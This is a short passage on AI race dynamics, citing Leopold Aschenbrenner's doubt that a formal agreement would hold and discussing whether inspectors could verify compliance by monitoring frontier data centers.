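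Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that even a formal agreement would hold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his comparison with climate treaties, which have struggled with what he considers a dramatically easier problem. AI may be easier in one respect, because almost everything people do emits carbon, while frontier AI requires huge data centers that only a few companies and governments can build. Under a treaty, inspectors could monitor those data centers. But developers who merely hoped that their rivals were reasoning as they did would have no inspectors, and a rival that changed its mind might be months ahead before anyone noticed.
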